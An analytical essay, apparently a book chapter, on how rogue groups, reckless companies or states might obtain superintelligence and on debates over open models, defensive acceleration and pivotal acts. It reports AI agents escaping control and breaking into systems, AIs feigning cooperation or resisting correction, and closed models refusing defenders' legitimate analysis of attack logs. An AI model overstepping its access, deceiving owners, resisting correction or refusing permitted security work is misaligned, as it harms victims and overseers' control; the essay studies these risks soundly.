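A thief could have a superintelligence almost as soon as its developer did, without doing any research or waiting for a public release. The obstacle is the developer's security, which may not be very good. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) reports participants' concern that security at many laboratories is still closer to that of a university or start-up. They saw threats from both outside intruders and disloyal employees, and feared that a company might not notice a theft. They considered stolen weights a geopolitical risk as well as a commercial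 one.

AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very fast AI progress, adapts a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at the lowest level can keep out amateurs, and one at the highest can withstand the most capable states. The forecast rates the security of model weights separately from that of algorithmic secrets, the methods a company uses to train its models. Secrets are most useful to a state or company with enough chips to use them, so a small group would much rather have the weights. However, secrets are probably harder to protect, because an employee can memorise them.

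AI may make it easier to steal a model. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. Those agents were out of control, and nobody had sent them to steal a model, but people who direct such agents on purpose could presumably break into systems at least as well. Defenders also have AI, and theirs is the best, so it is unclear who would win.

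A group that stole a superintelligent model would still have to run it. A few rented servers might be enough for one copy, but much of a superintelligence's power might come from having many copies work together, and running ten thousand would take a great many chips. The system might also refuse to work for the thieves, or pretend to cooperate. They could try to retrain it, but that would be risky with a system much cleverer than themselves, particularly if they had no experience of alignment.

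### Copying from outputs

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It can be legitimate, as when a company makes a smaller, cheaper version of its own system, but it can also let a rival gain some of the benefits of expensive research without paying for it. In April 2026 Epoch AI discussed distillation and hiring talented staff as ways for Chinese and open-model companies to compete with frontier developers.

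A rogue group would find distillation harder than a rival company would. It would need a capable model to start from and a very large number of answers from the system it wants to copy, and the developer may notice the requests and close the accounts. A weak model can also learn to imitate the style of an expert's answers without acquiring the expertise. Above all, distillation requires access to the system, so outsiders couldn't distill the first superintelligence if it stayed inside the laboratory that built it.

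So distillation is more of an indirect threat. An established company copies part of a frontier model's ability into its own model and publishes the weights, which a small group then downloads.

### A model without a laboratory

The remaining route is to get a fairly capable AI and have it work out how to build a better one. Aum's biologists failed because they lacked expertise, which the AI would supply. But there is good reason to doubt that this would work for a small group, because although anyone can use a downloaded model, improving it until it becomes a superintelligence probably takes the compute of a frontier laboratory.

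Cotra's rule of thumb is that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour × compute. Suppose a laboratory has a million chips and a rogue group has a thousand. The group has a thousandth of the compute for experiments. If AI does the research, the group also has about a thousandth of the labour, because AI researchers run on chips too. Its rate of discovery is √(1/1,000 × 1/1,000), or a thousandth of the laboratory's, so what the laboratory finds in a month would take the group about 83 years. Even if the group had as much labour as the laboratory, it would progress at √(1/1,000), or about a thirty-second, of the laboratory's speed, and a month's work would take more than two and a half years.

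The rule probably overstates the handicap. A thousand times as many researchers do not produce a thousand times as many discoveries, since they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. A very capable AI might also choose its experiments better and need fewer of them. But these effects would have to be enormous for a group with a thousand chips to keep up with one that has a million.

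This is strong evidence that a group in a basement won't overtake the frontier by its own efforts, but much weaker evidence that it will never have a superintelligence, because it can wait for other people to make the discoveries.

### What faster research does to the lag

Acceleration could help either side. The best evidence that it has begun is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which found a doubling of speed on well-specified tasks, relative to progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

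Epoch's figures imply that the frontier was gaining about two index points a month, since a four-month lag was worth eight points. Suppose the whole frontier doubles its speed, to about four points a month. If followers still take four months to match any given model, they will be 16 points behind instead of eight. If AI speeds up the followers just as much, they will stay eight points behind and match any given model in two months.

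The first outcome seems more likely than the second, at least for a while. Leading companies use their newest models months before anyone else, and they have more chips to run them on. They also have more reason to keep their methods secret. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment because the evidence could accelerate other developers. The redactions protected Anthropic's lead, but its explanation also suggests that it thinks others could make good use of the information.

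But followers are also advancing. They can rent or download AI that is only a few months old and use it to help write code and run experiments. They may also narrow the gap if the leaders slow down. Pazzanese reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would pause training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns. If every leading company paused for four months and the open developers continued at their current pace, the measured lag could disappear.

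But a rogue group does not need to be near the frontier. It needs a system above some fixed level of danger, and it may reach that level while falling further behind the leaders. Suppose that the first superintelligence takes a final training run of 10^28 operations. That is 20 times the estimate for Grok 4, and at the prices above it would cost about $14 billion. Suppose also that better methods divide the cost of reaching the same ability by three every year, and that these methods become public. If a group has a budget B, the number of years until it can afford the run is

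ln($14 billion / B) / ln 3.

The group waits 2.4 years with $1 billion and 6.9 years with $7 million. If AI makes methods improve twice as fast, the waits fall to 1.2 and 3.5 years. These numbers are invented, and real ones could be very different. Secrecy would lengthen the wait, and cheaper chips would shorten it. But faster improvement shortens the wait whenever the improved methods get out, however far ahead the leaders are by then.

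Faster research probably widens the gap between leaders and followers, and also brings a dangerous level of AI capability within reach of more people sooner. Which effect matters more depends on whether the leaders can use their advantage to stop the followers' systems.

### Other people's mistakes

Most of these routes depend on a mistake by somebody other than the rogue group. The Belfer Center's pre-mortem, which Casper and three colleagues published in October 2026, examines how choices at each stage of a model's life could contribute to a smaller disaster, the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI's help. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

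Developers, distributors and governments can make many mistakes that leave the routes above open. A developer can publish a model without first checking what hostile retraining would do to it, or can guard a closed model badly. A distributor, such as a website that hosts models, can offer versions that no longer refuse dangerous requests. A government can fail to require any testing or to act on the results.

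Casper told Pazzanese that the authors count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds. Casper predicts that a very large attack of this kind will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. The prediction would be wrong if the attackers built their own model, or got what they needed from a closed model with good safeguards.

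Terrorists' current use of AI supports the prediction. The jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI in combat and in its daily operations. Former members told Antonia Juelich, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, in interviews in 2025 and 2026 that they had started years earlier. Semafor, citing The New York Times, says that the group mostly uses closed models, which it did not have to build or download. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, also cites a test by the US Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency, whose investigators obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

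CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will go on exploiting AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with cumulative rather than revolutionary effects. That forecast is reasonable for the tools they have now, but we can infer little from it about a world in which everyday software is superintelligent, and an attack that kills 50 people is far smaller than one that ends civilisation. Attackers now use AI that other people have made available, and that would still be true with superintelligence, so the safeguards on those products matter more than the attackers' own technical skill.

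### Who has the means

Reckless companies and large states already have most of what they need to build superintelligence. They own chips, employ researchers and can get electricity, and they don't have to steal anything or hide. They still lack a method that works, but AI is helping them look for one. Some of these companies are outside the United States. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open models is narrowing the gap between China and the United States.

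A small pariah state may have skilled hackers, and it can keep a stolen model on its own territory, out of reach of the police. But it would probably struggle to get enough chips to train a superintelligence or to run a stolen one on a large scale. A rich cult or criminal organisation has similar problems and no territory. A lone extremist could only wait for somebody to publish or leak the weights and hope they ran on affordable hardware.

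A leak of model weights could make N, the number of actors able to build a catastrophic system, jump suddenly instead of growing gradually as knowledge spreads. N might stay at about ten for as long as building a superintelligence takes a frontier laboratory, then rise to 100,000 within a week of a leak. While N is ten, malice adds little risk. If each of the ten had a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying to cause a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of any attempt would be 0.01%. But if each had a 5% chance of recklessly going ahead with an unsafe system, the chance that at least one did so would be 40%. After a leak, with 100,000 able actors, the chance of a malicious attempt would rise to 63% a year. Reckless builders would be a danger even before a leak, and one of them could also be its source.

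## The case for many competing AIs

If 100,000 people could each run a superintelligence, a few would probably misuse it. Some people think the best protection against them is that the others would have one too. OpenAI's founders took this view when they announced the organisation in December 2015. It was then a non-profit that planned to make its AI freely available, and the journalist Steven Levy asked whether that would empower a "Dr. Evil". Sam Altman replied, in an exchange quoted in Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?*, that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more worried about a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else", because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

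The founders were also worried about Google. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, according to emails later disclosed in a lawsuit between them. In March 2016, their co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check.

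Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the case more bluntly to TIME in January 2024. He wanted AI to be as open as possible, so that progress would be fast and the bad guys would always trail behind. It would then be "my good AI against your bad AI", and smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones as police and armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open-source AI would end. LeCun answered that many Americans own very powerful weapons although only the police may legally use force. Asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

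LeCun once suggested, half-jokingly, building an AI solely to destroy a hostile one. His reasoning, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), was that with equal compute the specialist would win, because the hostile AI would have to spend some of its effort on taking over the world. Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, didn't dispute the joke itself but objected to the assumption that a dangerous AI would be malevolent, since an AI might do enormous harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

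### What has to be true

The argument needs five premises:

1. **Most users are benign.** They neither want a catastrophe nor risk one through carelessness.
2. **Benign AIs hold far more total resources.** Their owners have most of the chips, money and copies.
3. **No single AI gets far ahead.** Otherwise it could defeat all the others together.
4. **Defenders can act in time.** They notice an attack and stop it before the damage is irreversible.
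5. **The defenders' AIs are under control.** They do what their owners want, including when they fight other AIs.

Suppose a million people have equally good AI systems, and one person in 10,000 is malicious. The 100 attackers face 999,900 other people. If each of those people gives 1% of their system's time to defence, the defenders have about 100 times the attackers' resources. They can win as long as stopping an attack takes less than 100 times the resources needed to make it.

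That large margin depends on nobody pulling ahead. If the attackers' systems doubled in power every week while the others stayed the same, the attackers would catch up in under seven weeks. The defenders also have to work together. A police force can send a hundred officers after one gunman, but a million personal assistants have no commander, and their owners may not want to devote even 1% of their resources to protecting strangers. The interviewer's point about the monopoly on force is therefore an objection to the second premise, since resources scattered among a million owners may not combine into a defence.

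### The Model T bomb

Alexander's 2015 essay begins with a thought experiment. In 1920 a group of wealthy and learned people worry that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. They pay for their own research and learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is scarce enough for one country to monopolise. So they invent a bomb that anyone can make without uranium, using parts from a Model T engine. If the builder makes any mistake, it explodes on the workbench and destroys the whole hemisphere. The group sends instructions to every household in the world, and within a week explosions have destroyed both hemispheres.

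The households in this story cannot control what they build, even if none of them is malicious, so the story is an objection to the fifth premise. If that premise is false, giving AI to more well-meaning people adds to the danger.

Alexander thought the danger was a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, not Dr. Evil. If anyone, even Dr. Evil, could control the first superintelligence, things would have gone better than he expected. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test it for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving that team enough of a lead to be careful.

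Publishing everything removes that lead. Dr. Good's team works out the basic principles of AI and decides not to build a superintelligence until it has done the safety work, but posts its findings online. Dr. Amoral downloads them, runs them on a supercomputer, and creates something that nobody controls. The most careless person then decides for everybody when superintelligence gets built, much as the most optimistic builder does in the unilateralist's curse. This objection applies to the first premise as well as the fifth, because it isn't enough for most users to be careful.

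A sudden jump in capability would make matters worse. Alexander conceded that if AI improved slowly from below human level to above it, there would probably be many roughly equal AIs, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense. In a "hard takeoff", by contrast, an AI might be as clever as a cow on January 1 and be building a ring around the sun by February 1. Alexander gave two reasons to expect something like this:

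- **Evolution.** It took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. A small further gain in intelligence made an enormous practical difference.
- **Hardware.** Human brains have to fit through the birth canal, and computers do not. Once researchers had the basic principles, they might get from cow to human, and then well beyond, mostly by adding hardware.

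In a hard takeoff, the third and fourth premises both fail, because one AI gets far ahead and there is hardly any time between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controls the AIs. Tests would not help much either, since good behaviour in an AI about as intelligent as a cow is weak evidence of how a superhuman one will behave, and a superhuman one might resist correction.

So far, AI capabilities have risen over years rather than in the jump that Alexander feared, and several companies have stayed within months of each other. That is evidence for the third premise, but only for the period before AI does much of the research. An intelligence explosion could still produce such a jump.

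### Sutskever's email

On January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI was announced, an acquaintance sent Alexander's essay to Musk, who forwarded it to the other founders. Willison (2024) reproduces the main part of the reply from Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's leading scientists. Sutskever argued that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing would help with recruitment for the time being, and Musk answered, "Yup".

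The email retained the promise to share the benefits but dropped much of Altman's answer to Levy. If OpenAI alone knew how to build the most powerful AI, the public might still use many copies of it, but the copies would have the same flaws and the same owner. They could hardly protect people against OpenAI or against a fault in every copy.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks that spreading AI is not enough. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that do not hand power to a central authority. The first condition matters because, if attack is easier than defence, wide distribution leads either to catastrophe or to somebody who offers protection and then rules permanently. The second matters because a central protector can also be the source of the danger.

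Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and pocket testers can detect the new virus within a day of its sequencing. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. The outbreak dies out in two months.

Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and the 60% who cooperate infect nobody. Without filters, the average falls to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the disease still spreads. If filters have already halved transmission, the average is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the outbreak shrinks. The filters work no matter who released the virus, and they don't depend on one AI defeating another.

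Defensive acceleration is now a practical programme as well as a philosophy. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, launched a scheme for defensive acceleration companies after Buterin's original essay. In May 2026, according to Bankless, Buterin argued that AI could help programmers prove mathematically that their code does what they intend, and so remove flaws before hackers find them. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) wants the US government to pay for AI that learns what normal activity looks like and stops deviations from it, for example in a power grid or in orders for synthetic DNA. Nouri notes that ordinary chatbots will not do this.

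Buterin's critics in AI safety argued that superintelligence might be only six years away, too soon to rebuild the world's defences. Buterin called this the most compelling objection to his original essay. One of his two answers, in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), is that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings by then. This is a fair criticism of scenarios in which only the attacker gets faster. But the defence works only if the second-strongest AI is nearly as strong and under control, and its owners start before they know what the attack will be.

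Buterin also proposes a way to give defenders more time. If stricter legal liability for AI harms were not enough, he thinks governments should be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. For instance, large AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly permission that covered either every chip or none. Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralised defence, thus accepts a central off switch for most of the world's AI. The switch would not stop anyone from running a published model on consumer hardware, which he deliberately exempts.

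### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 much of the technology industry endorsed the argument that open models help defenders. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the industry's campaign to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the American frontier. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using such models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July 24 open letter, urged Washington not to restrict open models prematurely. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. Meta signed, as did Google and OpenAI even though both mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not.

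Most of the letter is about the business benefits of cheaper AI, more competition, and customers who do not depend on one supplier. It admits that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models of comparable ability when attackers use advanced AI. It also argues that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws in an open model, whereas relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter does not discuss superintelligence.

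The signatories had commercial reasons too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. The article also gives the best evidence for the letter's claim about defenders. After OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face that month, the company tried to analyse the attack records with other commercial closed models. Those models refused because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines.

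Defenders can get access to AI models without developers releasing the weights to everyone. The Next Web describes Anthropic's alternative, Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early use of its cyber models so that they can fix security flaws. Such access could have helped Hugging Face without helping criminals. But it lets a company decide who counts as a defender, and a small firm that hasn't been vetted may need help immediately.

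Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a reply on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban on open models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. This objection to the fourth premise holds even if the vast majority of users are benign. How well defence can keep up with attack is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between hacking and disease.

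### What changed Alexander's mind

By August 2026 Alexander no longer opposed open models. In his essay for Astral Codex Ten he calls himself neutral, though he doubts that they can last. In 2015 he had imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had them could become their own frontier laboratory. But progress has turned out to require enormous compute, so Dr. Amoral would now need a large company's supply of chips. Most candidates don't have that, but a reckless large company would.

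Another of Alexander's reasons is that the best closed models are, by his estimate, about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models are aligned and the open ones turn out to be dangerous, the closed ones will have six months to warn people and help them prepare, and will probably still have the advantage afterwards. Altman wanted no AI to get far ahead, whereas Alexander is reassured that the best AIs are ahead and may be in responsible hands. He also says that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the closed models might not be aligned.

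Alexander's remaining reason is political. Governments that had neglected terrorism and pandemics reacted strongly after 9/11 and COVID, and he expects them to ban open models after the first costly hack or small AI-assisted attack. Campaigning for a ban now would use up goodwill that safety advocates need for the danger of an AI takeover, which may come without a warning.

Waiting for a warning fails if, as he concedes, attempted attacks are too rare to provide one before a very large attack becomes possible. A late ban would also leave existing models in circulation, so waiting is safe only if no model published before the warning can cause a catastrophe.

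### Who would hold the power

Many supporters of open models worry more about concentrated power than about rogue users. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else, because a few companies would control what everybody reads and hears. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports a later talk in which LeCun compared people who would block open AI to the authorities who resisted the printing press. The comparison suits the AI LeCun has in mind, which spreads knowledge and will not reach human-level intelligence by present methods, but it is much less reassuring about a system that can act on its own.

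Buterin is more concerned about governments. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, he is wary of moving AI from private laboratories to states because political leaders such as Stalin and Mao deliberately caused some of history's worst catastrophes. He also expects safety rules to exempt the military, which he considers the most likely source of a disastrous superintelligence.

In his 2015 essay, Alexander responded to the fear of corporate power. He argued that if a company's AI grows stronger gradually, the government will notice and break the company up. If the AI can overpower the US military before anyone reacts, the world is in a fast takeoff, and giving everyone the research would be reckless. His argument works fairly well when a company controls the AI, but it fails if the government owns the AI or protects the company that does.

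Open weights only partly reduce a state's advantage over its citizens. A state can keep its best model secret, and even if it publishes the model, it still has far more chips than its citizens. Someone who can run one copy of a superintelligence is weak against an army that can run a million. The same inequality limits what a terrorist could do with a published model, provided the people with the million copies are trustworthy and can stop an attack in time.

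## The case for responsible builders staying ahead

If most of the power goes to whoever can run a million copies of a superintelligence, it matters a great deal who that is. Many people in AI conclude that careful developers should build superintelligence first. They argue that somebody will build it sooner or later and that nobody can stop every project, so the best protection is for people who take the dangers seriously to stay ahead of those who don't.

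A builder with a lead can use it to test its own system for longer, build defences for everyone, or stop other projects. Extra testing does not protect against a rogue group that builds its own system a year later. Suppose a careful builder has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. If it stands aside, there is a 50% chance that a reckless rival builds one, with a 30% chance of losing control, so the risk is 15%. If the careful builder goes first and its lead removes the risk from the rival, the total risk is 10%. But if the rival goes ahead as it would have anyway, and the leader's AI cannot contain the rival's, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%. Going first is safer in this example only if the leader reduces the risk from the rival, and most versions of the argument are vague about how it would do that.

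### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national race in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and thinks the American government will end up running the project to build it. In the chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", he warns that authoritarian states could use superintelligence to conquer the world and that rogue states could use it to threaten annihilation. He argues that in a close race both sides would rush through an intelligence explosion for fear of each other, while a healthy lead would give the democracies some margin for error, including time to work on alignment.

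Aschenbrenner also wants far better security, because he thinks the leading laboratories are practically handing their secrets to the Chinese government. Better security would help against rogue groups too, since a lead is worth little if somebody can steal it. To deal with those groups, he also proposes a nonproliferation regime, which a coalition of democracies would set up once it was ahead. He gives little detail about how the coalition would find a hidden project or what it would do about a country that refused inspections.

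In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at all cognitive tasks. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence procurement. Its recommendation covers how to get the technology first, but not how to use it against rival projects. The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for four years, until the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

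Washington has not followed most of Aschenbrenner's advice. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 check of his predictions, finds that most of the technical ones had come true or were on track. But the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, the democracies had not formed a coalition, and export controls had become looser. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a national race helps to create one. It cites the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that the world failed to eliminate existential threats in the twentieth century because governments treated them as problems of national defence instead of dangers to humanity. A supporter of the race could answer that China's leaders will decide whether to compete regardless of how American writers describe AI.

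### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei proposed a more diplomatic version, which he called an "entente" strategy, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and would eventually prefer the same bargain to competing with a stronger opponent.

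The offer might work on a government that wants medicines, growth and security, but not on a cult that wants the world to end. Military superiority would not help anyone find the cult's servers. Chip controls would hinder the cult, and member governments could police their own territory, but these are side effects of a plan for dealing with rival states.

A coalition also leaves out countries whose help it might need. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a response to Amodei's later policy proposals, argues that if the risks are as large as he thinks, governance must extend beyond the coalition. It calls for a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body would take years to create, whereas a few allies could start at once. Rivals may also cooperate against rogue groups without joining the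 same coalition. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two governments planned a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models, even as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was vital to stay ahead of China.

### Bengio's defensive laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposes a network of laboratories in several democracies whose only task would be to develop safe AI that can defend against rogue systems. He calls this a Plan B because he expects regulation to have gaps and some people to ignore it. He reasons that if humanity faces an enemy smarter than people, it will need help that is also smarter than people.

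The laboratories would keep secret both their defensive methods and any advances that made AI more capable. A rogue builder would probably start from the latest published research, so unpublished advances should keep the defenders ahead. The laboratories would share their work with each other, so a rogue AI created by one of them would face several good AIs of at least equal ability. The same arrangement would protect the world if one of the democracies became a dictatorship.

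Bengio wants the laboratories to be nonprofits, independent of any single government but funded mostly by governments. Investors would press a company to expand its market and keep discoveries from its rivals. A company would also be drawn to building autonomous AI because it could sell more of it, although AI that cannot act by itself is safer. National governments might want the technology for military or economic dominance, so the network's rules would forbid using it for either. An international organisation would coordinate the laboratories and might pool their computers.

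This is a more modest version of the idea that many AIs can restrain each other, with a few supervised laboratories in place of the general public. But research is harder to keep secret when more laboratories share it. If each laboratory had a 2% chance per year of leaking its work, ten laboratories would have an 18% chance a year of at least one leak. The defenders would also have no initial lead over a group that stole the network's research.

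Bengio's essay describes how the defenders would be organised in much more detail than how they would stop an attack. His examples of attacks are armies of AI trolls, millions of coordinated computer viruses, and engineered diseases. The laboratories would work with national security agencies to deploy countermeasures, but he does not say whether these would include breaking into a suspected group's computers, or who could order that. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to build AI that is guaranteed to be safe, so the laboratories would have to solve that problem before they could rely on their own systems.

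### The pivotal act

The most drastic version of this argument includes a way for the leader to stop a rogue group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that the first builders of an aligned, very powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single step large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one. In his view, someone less careful would otherwise build one soon afterwards, and everyone would die despite the first group's success.

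Yudkowsky's example is to have the AI make tiny machines that melt every advanced graphics chip in the world. That would stop a cult, a careless company and a hostile state at once, without anyone having to find them first. But he says he would not actually do this, and offers it as a rough indication of how powerful the AI would have to be, so the example does not supply a real plan.

Critics think that even planning a pivotal act, such as shutting down all rival laboratories by force, is dangerous. In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that a laboratory with such a plan gives its rivals, and every government, good reason to fear it. They might attack first or hurry to build their own AI. Secrecy would help only until somebody leaked the plan, and staff might stop trusting colleagues who were preparing to take control of the world's computing. Critch would rather have laboratories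 demonstrate the dangers of AI and leave enforcement to legitimate outside institutions. Supporters of a pivotal act doubt that such institutions would act in time.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that no single act has to be decisive. He expects aligned AIs to reduce the danger gradually by improving alignment research, convincing people that unaligned AI is dangerous, and taking up the opportunities that a hostile AI would have used to grow. This approach avoids open conflict with every other laboratory, but it requires the defenders' advantage to last and leaves much of the work to ordinary defence.

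The unilateralist's curse is also a problem. If ten laboratories could each carry out a pivotal act, the one most confident in its plan would probably be the one to act. Yudkowsky's institute now campaigns for an international halt instead.

### When everyone's AI obeys

It might seem that the leader could relax once researchers had solved alignment and careless builders were no longer a threat. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, disagrees in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). His argument runs as follows:

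1. Developers will probably align the first AIs to follow orders, because obedience is easier to specify than good values and is what the owners want.
2. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first owners will probably not carry out a pivotal act, since it would be risky and perhaps bloody.
3. More people will then acquire obedient AIs, which will become able to improve themselves.
4. Eventually one owner will order an AI to hide, increase its own intelligence, develop weapons and attack.

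Whoever does this first will probably win, and even peaceful owners may consider it because they fear somebody else will. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that many people play only once, so nobody gets a chance to learn or retaliate.

Suppose a hidden AI spends all its effort on growth and doubles in strength every month. A peaceful owner's AI spends half its effort on useful work and doubles every two months. If they start equally strong, the hidden AI will be 64 times as strong after a year. A thousand peaceful owners who pooled their AIs would still be stronger at that point, but the hidden AI would overtake their combined strength after 20 months, so their numbers would only give them time to find it.

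Monthly doubling requires chips, electricity and eventually factories, which are hard to hide. A cult with a thousand rented chips could not keep doubling for long, but a state with its own industry and remote territory might. The argument is therefore more convincing about governments and large companies than about terrorists, unless AI becomes able to do much more with little hardware.

Altman once hoped that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad one. If Herd is right, each additional owner is another person who might give the order, so people who accept his argument have reason to oppose distribution. One alternative is a monopoly. Its holder would have no rival to fear, but everyone else would have to trust that holder. Another is nonproliferation, in which a few governments hold self-improving AI, watch each other, and prevent anybody else from getting it. Herd does not consider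 disaster inevitable. If a few owners could reliably detect hidden projects, nobody would gain by starting one.

### Whether the leader can be trusted

A leader that can overpower everyone might become the rogue actor. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as ranking his own industry just after authoritarian governments as a source of risk, because AI companies control large data centres, have the most expertise, and could influence many millions of users. In response to this risk, Bengio proposes dividing the lead among several laboratories, while Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside the companies.

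A well-meaning leader could also lose control of its AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out a tension in Amodei's argument. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China, he treats the same systems as obedient tools of whichever government owns them. The usual reply is that the danger depends on who builds the AI. In Amodei's view, Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has had similar, less serious incidents. Even if American companies are more careful, being ahead has not made their systems reliably controllable.

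### "We must pace the frontier"

By September 2026, Amodei thought even the leaders were moving too fast, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. After the Hugging Face break-in, he also feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

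He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek a mutually verifiable agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

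In the essay, Amodei still holds the central claim of the case for leading, that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers and that a Chinese lead would allow China to dominate democracies militarily. According to Bauschard, he would have democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead. But he no longer thinks the responsible builder should move as fast as it can. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

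In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel published in November, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic's strategy was ever to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. He says its "race to the top" means setting an example that competitors have to match, for instance because good researchers prefer to work for careful companies. He admits that the example works better when the company is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers Anthropic's own standards far too low, and especially because Amodei says a company can also set an example from second place.

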